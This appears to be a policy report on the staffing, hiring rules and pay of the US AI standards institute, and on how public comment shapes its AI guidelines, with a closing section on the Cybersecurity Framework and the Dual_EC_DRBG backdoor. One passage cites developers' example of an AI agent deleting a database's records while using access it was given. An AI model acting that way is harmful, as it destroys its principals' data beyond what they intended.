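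According to NIST's budget tables, its AI program had 81 jobs in FY2025 but got only 67 full-time years of work out of them. That gap of 17% was the same as for NIST's whole research account. If competition from AI companies had been the main reason for empty jobs, the gap should have been larger in the AI program than among NIST's chemists and physicists. A hiring freeze and the departures seem to have mattered more that year, although the figures include AI staff outside the institute.

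The institute began recruiting again in December 2025, when it advertised for AI research scientists. In February 2026 it sought technical staff for the team that assesses frontier models. ABC News reported that more people have left since, but did not give a number. By 30 September 2026, NIST's careers page for the institute listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time".

### What the staffing targets are worth

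NIST's request for 34 more people is the most detailed public target. Fourteen of the jobs are for research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists. Fifteen are for other technical staff, including computer scientists, data scientists and the two hacking specialists, and five are for managers and support staff. Only one job title, "AI Standards Architect", mentions standards. None mentions biology or chemistry, although NIST gives chemical and biological threats as a reason for the money. Two "physical scientists" may be meant to cover those fields.

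NIST justifies the 34 jobs by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the institute and does not break them down by task. The Institute for Progress calculated its figures of $26 million and $84 million a year task by task, but they cover computing as well as staff. At roughly two people per million dollars, those sums would pay for 52 and 168 people. The $100 million that Obernolte favors would pay for 200, and nobody has published a list of what all 200 would do.

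The bills in Congress limit special hires but set no targets for the institute's total staff. For example, Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists the institute's duties at length and authorizes $10 million for FY2027, but doesn't specify how many staff it should have.

Adding 34 people to the existing staff looks about right for a basic testing service, but would be too few for everything in the AI Action Plan. As a rough estimate, if an evaluation as thorough as the one of GLM-5.2 occupies eight people for three weeks, evaluating 30 models a year would take 720 weeks of work, or 16 people who each work 45 weeks. If each evaluation occupies fifteen people, the institute would need 30 people. They would only run tests, and others would have to build new ones, write guidelines, deal with companies and brief officials. A better estimate would require NIST to disclose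 how many weeks of work its evaluations take.

### The ways to hire someone

In ordinary competitive hiring, NIST writes a job description, assigns it a grade and advertises it on the government's jobs website. Personnel staff check which applicants meet the minimum requirements, rate them and give preference to military veterans. A manager then chooses from the best-rated group, and the candidate goes through a background check. Across the government, this process took about 100 days on average in FY2023. A security clearance can add months, and NIST has advertised at least one job that needs access to some of the most restricted intelligence.

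The institute's hiring rules can exclude good candidates. Applicants for the senior technical grade, which covers ten of the 34 new jobs, need a year of advanced experience that includes leading technical teams, according to a federal listing from NIST. Unpaid experience counts, but a strong researcher two years out of graduate school may never have led a team. The institute also hires only US citizens, which excludes many of the people who build frontier models in the United States. Employees must work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

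Direct hire is faster because an agency with a severe shortage of candidates can skip the rating and the veterans' preference and pick any qualified applicant. NIST used this authority for the institute's February 2026 vacancy and, a year earlier, for its *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), a temporary post in Washington or San Francisco. Applications for the earlier post were open from 16 to 22 January 2025, and Trump froze federal hiring on 20 January. Direct hire does not raise the pay or remove the background check.

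To pay more, NIST can appoint people as critical technical experts. A 2022 law lets it fill up to 15 of these positions across the whole agency without following the usual rules on appointments and pay. Each expert can earn as much as the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000. The authority expires in August 2027 unless Congress extends it.

NIST can also borrow employees from universities, state governments and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Each loan can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The employee can keep their old salary, and NIST can repay the employer for some or all of it. AI companies can't lend staff this way because they operate for profit.

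Guest researchers and fellows come under looser arrangements. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, offered guest positions and joint work with nonprofits as well as federal jobs. The institute's Applied Systems team also takes part in a National Academies research program that accepts applications twice a year. According to NIST, its computing laboratory has a similar scheme in which a partner university pays the participants and non-US citizens may apply. That could give NIST access to foreign researchers it can't employ, though probably not for work on secret or unreleased models.

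Finally, the institute can hire a contractor. The contractor can pay its employees whatever it wants, but they may not make decisions that the law reserves for government officials. For example, they can build and run a test, but they can't decide what the government should do about the result.

| Route | Limit on pay | Limit on numbers | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | $195,200 in late 2025 | Budget only | Permanent or temporary |
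| Direct hire | The same | Budget only | Permanent or temporary |
| Critical technical expert | About $290,000 | 15 across NIST | No fixed term, but no new appointments after August 2027 |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The lender's usual salary | Budget only | Two years, plus up to two more |
| Guest researcher or fellow | Depends on who pays | Depends on the program | Depends on the program |
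| Contractor | No federal pay scale | Budget only | Set by the contract |

### Federal pay and company pay

In December 2025, CAISI advertised a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist. NIST can't easily offer more, because the upper figure was the general ceiling on federal salaries of this kind.

That same month OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on measuring dangerous abilities such as hacking, for $555,000 a year plus shares. That job is more senior than most at the institute. Research engineers at Anthropic are a fairer comparison. Their advertised salaries in 2025 generally started at around $300,000, also before shares, so the institute's best-paid scientist would earn about two-thirds of a starting salary there. At a successful company, the shares can be worth more than the salary.

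NIST isn't planning to pay the maximum either. In its request, it budgeted $169,279 for each of the ten senior jobs, about $26,000 below the ceiling. Raising all ten to the ceiling would cost about $260,000 a year, less than 2% of the increase it requested. The higher pay would help, but probably not enough to win over someone with an offer from OpenAI.

The expert authority would narrow the gap much more. Paying 15 experts about $290,000 each instead of $169,279 would cost an extra $1.8 million a year before benefits. The institute could afford that under the FY2027 request if it spent less on contracts or equipment.

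### The limit of 15 experts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee approved in June, would give the institute its own authority to hire critical technical experts. The bill has the same pay ceiling and limit of 15 experts as the 2022 law. It would still be a real gain, because the institute would no longer have to share its places with NIST's quantum physicists and other specialists. Fifteen people would fill about half of the 29 technical jobs in NIST's request, but they would make up less than a tenth of an institute of 200.

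The draft's limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", but the same subsection also contains the general power to appoint the institute's officers and employees. Read literally, it would allow only 15 appointments of any kind. The sponsors can't have meant to shrink the institute, and NIST could presumably keep hiring under its older powers, but the wording should be fixed in case a lawyer at a budget office reads it literally.

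Obernolte's amendment would have removed the limit of 15 and let the institute hire "a sufficient number of technical experts", according to the House Science Committee's record. Roll Call reported that he withdrew it after acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. That is a weak reason to keep the limit at 15, since nobody has explained how that number was chosen. The drafters most likely copied it from the 2022 law. A limit is useful because an agency that can pay anyone $290,000 may soon pay managers that much, but Congress could address this by restricting the authority to people who build or run tests.

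Two other bills would change the existing authority for all of NIST. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a new version of the Cantwell-Young bill, would raise the limit from 15 to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035. Lieu's bill would keep the limit at 15 and extend the authority by two years. The broader Obernolte-Trahan draft would also let the institute pay experts more than the usual federal maximum, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

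If none of these passes by August 2027, NIST will lose its power to hire new experts at the higher rate just as it is trying to fill the jobs in its FY2027 request. Extending the date costs nothing by itself, so it should be the easiest part for Congress to agree on.

### Recruits from companies and advocacy groups

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that builds them or at one of a few nonprofits that study AI risk. Someone who has trained one knows which tricks bring out abilities that a standard test misses. They may also know which steps a developer is likely to have rushed or skipped. If the institute refused to hire these people, it would have to train its own testers, some of whom would leave for the companies.

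Experts hired from AI companies may favor a former employer or hope to return to it. People also leave the institute for those companies. Kelly, who had led the institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had earlier signed one of its first two research agreements with the company. There is no sign that this affected any test, but a competitor might understandably worry.

The dispute extended to the director's job in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and dropped him within days. His work at Anthropic may have been the reason, but the department did not say so. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's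 first term.

Federal ethics rules already handle financial conflicts of interest fairly well. It is a crime for an employee to work on a matter that affects their own finances, so a tester who owns shares in a developer has to sell them or avoid working on its models. New employees also normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. NIST has required staff in some jobs to report their financial interests confidentially within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

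Recusal works less well in a small office. If only three people can run the hardest hacking tests and one of them came from OpenAI, the institute loses a third of that team whenever OpenAI has a new model. That person could still test Anthropic's models, but a bad result for Anthropic might raise the value of any OpenAI shares they had kept. Selling the shares is the better solution. Federal employees who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell.

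Recruits from advocacy groups may own no shares but have strong opinions that could affect their work. In 2024, NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over the choice of a former OpenAI researcher, partly because of his links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. A disclosure form won't reveal a recruit's opinions, and an employer should not screen for them. It is better to have a second person rerun important tests and to publish the methods, so that outsiders can see whether someone's opinions affected the result. Lieu's bill would help a little by giving staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

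The U.S. Senate bill would require fellows, contractors and anyone else who works on AI for an agency without being a federal employee to certify that they will not carry out functions reserved for government. The head of the agency would also have to sign the certification and send a copy to the White House budget office and Congress within 30 days. Each year an inspector general would report how many such people the agency used, who paid them and what they did.

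The audit is a good idea, because Congress could see if one donor or company was paying for a large part of the institute's work. The certificates seem less useful. They don't show whether a fellow has a conflict of interest, and the extra signatures would slow down what is otherwise NIST's most flexible way to bring in experts. They also don't apply to people who leave an advocacy group and become ordinary employees.

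### Is pay the main obstacle?

The institute's salaries are more than $100,000 a year below the companies', not counting shares. NIST has formally declared a severe shortage of candidates, and Kratsios told Congress that the experts can easily earn more elsewhere. Higher pay would surely help to recruit senior people with families and mortgages in San Francisco.

Britain's experience, however, suggests that pay is not decisive. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary is close to $195,000, almost exactly the American maximum, yet the British institute built a much larger staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays these salaries by adding an allowance for technical skill to normal civil service pay.

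The comparison is imperfect because many British engineers have worse job options than engineers in San Francisco, which makes £145,000 more attractive to them. The British civil service can also hire citizens of Ireland and the Commonwealth, which includes Canada, Australia and India. But Google DeepMind is based in London and the large American developers have offices there, so the British institute does compete with companies that pay far more. It has had steady funding and support from ministers under two governments, which the American institute has lacked.

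FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* partly blames federal hiring rules that make it hard to recruit technical people quickly and to keep them. Three months is a long wait for a candidate who has another offer. NIST already has direct-hire authority, which removes some of the delay, so slow hiring is probably a smaller problem for the institute than for agencies that must use the ordinary process.

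Job insecurity looks more serious. Burns was ready to leave Anthropic for a government salary but lost the job within days. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced both men out. In October Reuters relayed news that three more senior officials were to move to the White House. A researcher thinking of joining would reasonably ask who their boss will be in six months. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives offers only limited reassurance, since the section that creates the institute would expire after five years.

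None of the teams is hiring now, though, so a higher pay ceiling wouldn't fill any jobs. NIST has not explained why, but the notice that they aren't hiring dates from the day before FY2027 began without a regular budget. Money does seem to be the main obstacle, but mostly because the institute lacks funds for more jobs.

Once Congress provides those funds, stable leadership will probably help ordinary recruitment more than higher pay, and the expert authority can help with the few specialists NIST could not otherwise hire. This judgment rests on limited evidence, which NIST could improve by recording how many candidates turn down an offer and why. The House committee's bill would require a yearly report to Congress on gaps in the institute's staff, and that report could include the refusals.

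## How outside input becomes an AI guideline or standard

The institute can't hire every expert it needs, but many will advise it for free. NIST usually publishes its AI guidelines as drafts and invites anyone to comment, and the comments can change a draft substantially. In 2024 the institute heard from more than 70 experts about its guideline on the misuse of AI, then rewrote large parts of it. NIST alone decides which suggestions to accept, and even a carefully revised draft can stall. The misuse guideline was still a draft in March 2026.

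### The law behind voluntary standards

The US government generally prefers to adopt technical standards from private standards bodies instead of writing its own. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless this would break another law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must explain why to the White House budget office. The act also requires agencies to take part in the standards bodies' work when this serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. NIST coordinates the agencies' standards work.

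The budget office's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus standards body. Interested parties must be able to join, no single interest may dominate, and members must have fair procedures and a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement after the members have considered objections, so one company can't veto a standard. Federal officials may join committees and vote, but they should not dominate.

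The government follows this policy because writing its own test for every product it bought would force suppliers to pass one test for federal buyers and another for everyone else. Private experts also know more than officials about most of the products.

Neither the act nor the circular requires NIST to ask for comments on its own guidelines. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to take comments on most binding regulations and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down a regulation if the agency doesn't. These duties don't apply to voluntary guidelines. NIST asks for comments because it needs the information, and probably because companies are more likely to follow advice they helped write. Unlike a member of a standards body, a commenter whom NIST ignores can't appeal.

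### From first question to finished document

A guideline often begins with a request for information, in which NIST asks questions before drafting it. NIST issued one after Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Axios (2024) reported that Meta wanted NIST to fill gaps on generative AI and use standards work already under way, while Anthropic wrote mostly about benchmarks. Amazon asked NIST to take account of existing technical standards. Advice at this stage can influence which subjects NIST covers, so it may matter more than later corrections to the wording. NIST may also hold workshops, where its staff can ask follow-up questions.

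Staff then write a draft and announce it with a deadline for comments. A Federal Register (2024) notice published on 7 May covered four drafts and set a deadline of 2 June for all of them. A large company could give each draft to a different team, but a charity with one technologist would probably have had to choose which drafts to comment on.

CAISI publicly lists who commented on one of the drafts from that spring. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman, the National Fair Housing Alliance, several private individuals, and the attorney general of Tennessee together with 13 states. Many of the comments arrived on the last day.

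After the deadline, staff read the comments and revise the text. If the changes are large, they may publish a second draft and ask for comments again. NIST then publishes the final version under a NIST number, free to download. For many guidelines, the process ends there.

To turn the text into a voluntary consensus standard, someone has to propose it to a standards body, whose committee can rewrite any part of it. At ISO, national members vote on the result, and a new standard usually takes about three years.

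### Who can take part, and at what cost

The main ways to contribute differ a good deal in who can use them and how much outsiders can see.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it costs them | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of 2024 | Organizations that NIST accepted and that signed a research agreement with it | Staff time, plus any expertise, data or tools they offered | The list of members, but little of their discussions |
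| Research agreement with the institute | Developers and outside evaluators | Time from engineers and lawyers, and exposure of a model's weak points | The agreement's existence and whatever officials release |
| Written comment | Anyone | Time to read the draft and write | The comment, if NIST posts it or someone requests it under freedom of information law |
| Listening session | People who apply to a NIST session, or whom an organization gathers for one | A meeting and some preparation | Depends on what NIST or the host publishes |
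| Zero draft | Anyone | The same as a written comment | Written submissions |
| Committee of a standards body | Members of the body, often through a national delegation | Usually fees and travel, sometimes for years | The final standard, which readers often have to buy |

The Commerce Department launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including companies, universities and advocacy groups. They joined working groups on subjects such as testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model's safeguards), where they could talk to the institute while it was still developing its guidelines. Some members also sent public comments later, giving them a second chance to influence the same text. Outsiders can't tell how much the private discussions changed the guidelines.

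The consortium's purpose changed with the administration. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, still described itself as an active member that month. NIST has since put its main questions about benchmarks, agents and new standards to the general public, so consortium membership now seems to matter less.

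### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to help standards bodies work faster and hear from more people. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, describes the project in *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025). NIST collects views on a subject and writes as complete a draft as it can, called a zero draft. It then gives the draft to a standards body, whose committee can start from that text.

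The project responds to two complaints NIST kept hearing. According to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Dunietz, people wanted some AI standards as soon as possible, and they wanted many more kinds of experts, from more places, to help write them. These aims usually conflict because a committee slows down as it grows. With a zero draft, NIST tries to avoid this conflict by collecting the wider advice before the formal committee meets.

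NIST makes it easy to comment on its drafts. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline, invited marked-up copies, lists of concerns, letters or any other convenient format. Organizations could also arrange group discussions with NIST. Another outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), prints NIST's reasoning in italics or boxes beside the proposed content, so readers can object to the reasons as well as the text. Businesses seem to like the approach, which Richards (2025) praised as thoughtful and inclusive in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

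NIST's "zero drafts" project has moved slowly. NIST chose testing and documentation as the first two subjects, and took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025 and on the documentation outline until 17 October. The first full draft came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. It covered documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), so the testing draft had fallen behind although its outline came first. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final".

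A standards body would receive the draft only after that. The project could still save a year or more if the committee accepts most of the text, but if the members reopen every question, NIST will have added a long stage to an already slow process. The committee could also cut what the wider group of participants contributed, because a nonprofit can get a paragraph into a zero draft without having anyone on the committee to defend it.

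### How comments changed the guideline on misuse

The best-documented example is NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024 and a revision under the same title (2025) the following January. Both versions concern large general-purpose models that could help someone do things such as build a weapon or attack computers. They advise developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, test the model, choose safeguards before release, and watch for misuse afterwards.

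NIST's announcement of the revision, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the main changes but doesn't match them to comments. Tracing a change to a comment requires comparing both versions of the guidelines with the letters people sent. This can show that NIST made a change a group asked for, but not that the request was the reason.

Several groups saw their own influence in the new text. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. CDT found several of its themes in the text. So did the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants much stricter oversight, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). They may all be right, since their requests overlapped.

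The clearest request from both industry and universities was that NIST judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with older models and other tools. The AI Alliance wanted this to keep the guideline proportionate, especially for open models. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) argued that a test for biological risk should compare a model with search engines and Wikipedia. Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Request for Comment* (2024) also favored continued open release unless there was evidence of marginal risk.

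NIST accepted this. It limited the January draft to "additional or novel" risk and told developers to measure that risk against the tools attackers already have. The change is smaller than it looks, because the July draft already recommended comparing a model with the alternatives. NIST turned that recommendation into a principle for the whole document. NIST also had its own reason to make the change, since another Commerce Department agency had used the same test in a report that July.

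The principle has a weakness that the January draft doesn't address. If ten models in a row each make an attack slightly easier than the one before, no single model adds much risk, but the ten together may add a lot. A developer could avoid this by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor.

The July draft advised each developer to decide in advance how much misuse risk was unacceptable, and to release a model only if its risk was below that level. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues objected that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably enough to do this. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, and Schuett also belonged to one of the consortium's working groups.

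Suppose a developer decides to accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of its model contributing to a deadly attack. It has no good way to check whether the real chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Schuett and colleagues preferred capability thresholds for this decision. For example, a developer could commit to adding certain safeguards once its model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Testers can check much more easily whether a model has that ability. Risk estimates would then mainly help developers choose the thresholds.

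NIST accepted half of this advice. In the January draft, it dropped the risk thresholds and asked developers to match each worrying capability with suitable safeguards. But it didn't ask them to set capability thresholds in advance, so they have more freedom to decide later what a result means. NIST also softened the wording on risky releases. The July draft told developers to consider modifying, delaying or canceling them, but the January draft no longer mentions canceling.

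CDT and Data & Society (2024), a research institute that studies technology's social effects, had also asked for more openness about how developers decide which risks are acceptable. The July draft suggested that developers document their thresholds, but in January, contrary to this request, NIST replaced the thresholds with the procedure and criteria for choosing safeguards. Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold much more easily than they can prove that it broke a procedure.

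**Bias and discrimination.** The civil society groups mainly asked for a wider scope. The July draft explicitly left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's invention of false information). CDT and Data & Society warned that this might lead developers to care less about misuse that harms marginalized groups. They also argued that bias and misuse are hard to separate. For instance, fake sexual images mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. Automated filters disproportionately remove ordinary images of LGBTQ+ people, so a safeguard against the fakes could fail the people who most need it.

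NIST refused. It deleted the sentence that named the three subjects, but the guideline still deals only with deliberate misuse and refers readers to other documents for the rest. CDT (2025) agreed that a single document couldn't cover every risk and thanked the institute for making the limits clearer.

CDT was less satisfied with the advice on independent experts. The July draft told developers to rely on outside red teams that were "meaningfully independent" of them. The January version made independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives. CDT asked the institute to explicitly recommend using independent experts, both on red teams and when developers design tests and imagine possible attackers.

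SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members in software and information, wanted guidance for all the companies that handle a model, not just its developer. According to its own summary, it also asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where the technical methods didn't exist yet. NIST had called its objectives aspirational in the July draft, but it calls them targets in the January draft, though it acknowledges in a footnote that developers may not be able to meet them all.

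Schuett and colleagues asked for a clearer definition of the models the guideline covers. They estimated that at least 180 public models met the definition's criteria for size and training method, although few if any seemed to pose serious risks. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. MIRI, a research nonprofit that worries about AI escaping human control, noted in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that guidance was needed on accidents and on models that pursue the wrong goals.

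| Request | Who made it | What the January draft did |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the whole supply chain | AI Alliance, SIIA, Stanford HAI | Added a section for eight groups, from cloud companies to the public, but kept its focus on developers |
| Don't treat open models as if secrecy were always necessary | AI Alliance | Added "if necessary" to the objective on protecting models from theft |
| Let defenders use new models early to find and fix flaws | Princeton CITP | Added work with security professionals as an example of staged release |
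| Test for misuse of AI agents | Princeton CITP | Added no practice for agents in the main text |
| Define the covered models more clearly | Schuett and colleagues | Kept essentially the same definition |
| Require a safety case | Schuett and colleagues | Asked for evidence that safeguards are adequate, but not for a full safety case |
| Write guidance on accidents and misalignment | MIRI | Left accidental harm out of scope |

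Industry got much of what it asked for in the revision, and universities and research centers got about as much. Civil society groups got less, mainly because their largest request would have required a different document. NIST was most willing to accept changes that made the guideline easier to apply or gave developers more discretion.

### Why the misuse guideline stalled

NIST published the January draft on 15 January 2025, about four months after comments on the first draft closed, which was quick for a document with two long new appendices, on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Five days later Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the draft and supplied its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

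NIST accepted comments until 15 March, and CDT and the Center for AI Policy both sent further suggestions. A year after that deadline, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* page (2024) still listed AI 800-1 as a second public draft, but the page had not been updated since January 2025.

NIST could have finished the guideline without the order, because the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which is still law. The most likely explanation is that the new administration had other priorities. The text is still free for anyone to use, but a company that wants to follow official advice has less reason to adopt an abandoned draft. Those who commented in 2025 cannot tell whether anyone considered their points.

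### Benchmarks and agents in 2026

The institute's next large guideline, NIST AI 800-2, covers a narrower subject, benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. It is meant to make the results valid and easy for others to reproduce. CAISI took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026.

The subject is technical, but civil rights groups commented as well as engineers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its authors' research into how reliably AI agents do the same task. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights groups, praised the effort to improve evaluations and asked NIST to expand it. The details matter to these groups because a lender or landlord may rely on a benchmark to decide that a model is good enough to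 use.

By July 2026, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, referred evaluators to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. A NIST guideline can evidently have some influence long before any standards body votes on it.

The institute launched the broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer and what the owner has allowed it to do.

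The initiative began by asking for information. Comments on agent security were due on 9 March and comments on a paper about agent identity on 2 April, according to Pillsbury (2026). NIST also planned online listening sessions about obstacles to using AI in finance and elsewhere, with submissions due by 20 March. The deadline for AI 800-2 was 31 March, so anyone who wanted to contribute to everything had four deadlines in 25 days. Pillsbury advised institutions to get involved early, before the results affected government purchasing and the demands of financial supervisors. The advice is sensible for a bank with a law firm, but a small software company would find it much harder to follow.

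NIST set these deadlines for the public and promised that research and guidelines would follow, but its record of producing them is mixed. The second draft of AI 800-1 took four months. The documentation zero draft appeared nine months after comments closed on its outline, and the testing zero draft had still not appeared after ten. Despite the reported halt in publishing the institute's research, NIST was still taking comments in November on its draft about measuring uplift.

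### What each kind of participant knows

The responses to the request on agent security show why NIST needs several kinds of participant. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarized filings from AI developers, a defense contractor, university researchers and advocacy groups, among others. The respondents often agreed that the field needed shared tools but noticed different problems.

Developers see how agents fail in use. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using legitimate access. If a company gives an agent the password to a database and the agent deletes the records, there may be no intruder to report. An outside researcher might never learn of such a case. Google asked for benchmarks made specifically for agents, which would help its own engineers and those elsewhere.

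Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed a public catalog of AI vulnerabilities like the one that gives each known software flaw a number. Such a catalog lets a hospital and its software supplier confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Another group suggested using the existing centers through which companies in the same industry warn each other about attacks.

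University researchers can measure things that a seller might not want to advertise. The Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, which today's agents don't manage. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one. A standard for agents in power stations would have to be much stricter than one for agents that book restaurants.

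Developers of open models know which advice they can't follow. The AI Alliance told NIST in 2024 that the July draft called for developers to monitor how people used a model and withdraw access if necessary. A developer can do neither once anyone can download the model. Companies that sell access to closed models had less reason to notice this problem.

Advocacy groups are more likely to know who gets hurt. CDT and Data & Society pointed out that filters remove pictures of LGBTQ+ people. This came from published research that any developer could have read, but a team working on weapons risks probably wouldn't have looked for it. However, advocacy groups usually can't test an unreleased model. The independent experts from several fields that CDT requested would be more useful than another round of written comments, because they could examine the model while its developer still had time to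 change it.

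## Whether outside input makes standards secure and workable

NIST can take advice from developers, universities and advocacy groups and still produce a bad standard. A good standard must be secure, meaning that it holds up against a capable attacker, and workable, meaning that firms of different sizes can afford to meet it and can show a customer or an official that they have.

Security and workability can conflict. If a standard required experts to attack every AI agent for ten weeks, they would find many weaknesses, but a company with six employees couldn't pay for the testing. The same company could finish a short checklist in an afternoon, but that would do little to stop a good hacker. Public comment tends to favor the checklist, because many of the people who comment will have to comply with the result, and most of the people whom attacks would harm don't know there is a draft.

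Past experience suggests that outside input usually makes a standard easier to use. It makes the standard more secure only if someone competent and independent can judge the advice.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from hackers. ASIS International's *NIST Releases Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reports that NIST dealt with more than 3,000 people and organizations while writing it. NIST held five workshops, and its draft drew 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 comments, according to its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014). It posted all of them online. NIST published the final version on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

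The framework sorts security work under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lists existing standards that a firm can use for each. Commenters asked NIST to make clear that the listed standards were only examples and that the framework was voluntary. A bank and a water utility can therefore both follow it while taking quite different security measures.

Comments also led NIST to replace the separate method it had drafted for protecting privacy. Many commenters had objected that the method didn't reflect what companies generally did, and NIST adopted an alternative that stakeholders had proposed. The change probably made the framework more acceptable, but common practice is a poor test of whether privacy protection is good enough.

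NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that 30% of US organizations used the Cybersecurity Framework by early 2016, and names Apple, Bank of America and Pacific Gas & Electric among the users. Use could range from reorganizing a security department to borrowing the framework's five headings for a presentation.

There is much less evidence that the framework stopped attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed 12 organizations for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), and all of them used the framework and reported benefits. A follow-up, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), found that the responsible agencies had measured adoption in only 3 of 16 infrastructure sectors and could not identify any improvement in 11.

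The best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of the recommended security measures by about 32%. These utilities had all requested and received a technical assessment, which may explain some of the increase. GAO's summary also doesn't show whether the utilities had fewer break-ins.

The framework is good evidence that a voluntary document can spread widely when the people who will use it help write it. Its speed will be hard to repeat for AI, because NIST was mostly organizing existing practice, including more than a decade of its own guidance, whereas many methods for testing AI agents or measuring dangerous abilities are still new and disputed.

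### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption gives a clearer test of security, because outsiders can prove that an algorithm is weak. In 2006 NIST published a guideline with four methods for generating random-looking numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA).

The method uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one can "multiply" a point by a number. Reversing the multiplication is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step, it does the following:

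1. It computes the point sQ and releases most of the bits of that point's horizontal coordinate as output.
2. It computes the point sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d, set P = dQ and kept d private. This person can work out nearly all of sQ from the output. In the version with the smallest curve, the output leaves out 16 bits, so a computer can easily try all of the about 65,000 possibilities. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the generator's next secret. The person can then predict the numbers that follow and any keys made from them.

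By 2005, members of the private standards committee working on the same method knew that it could contain such a trapdoor. In 2006, researchers showed that its output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, since each discarded bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must check. The NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

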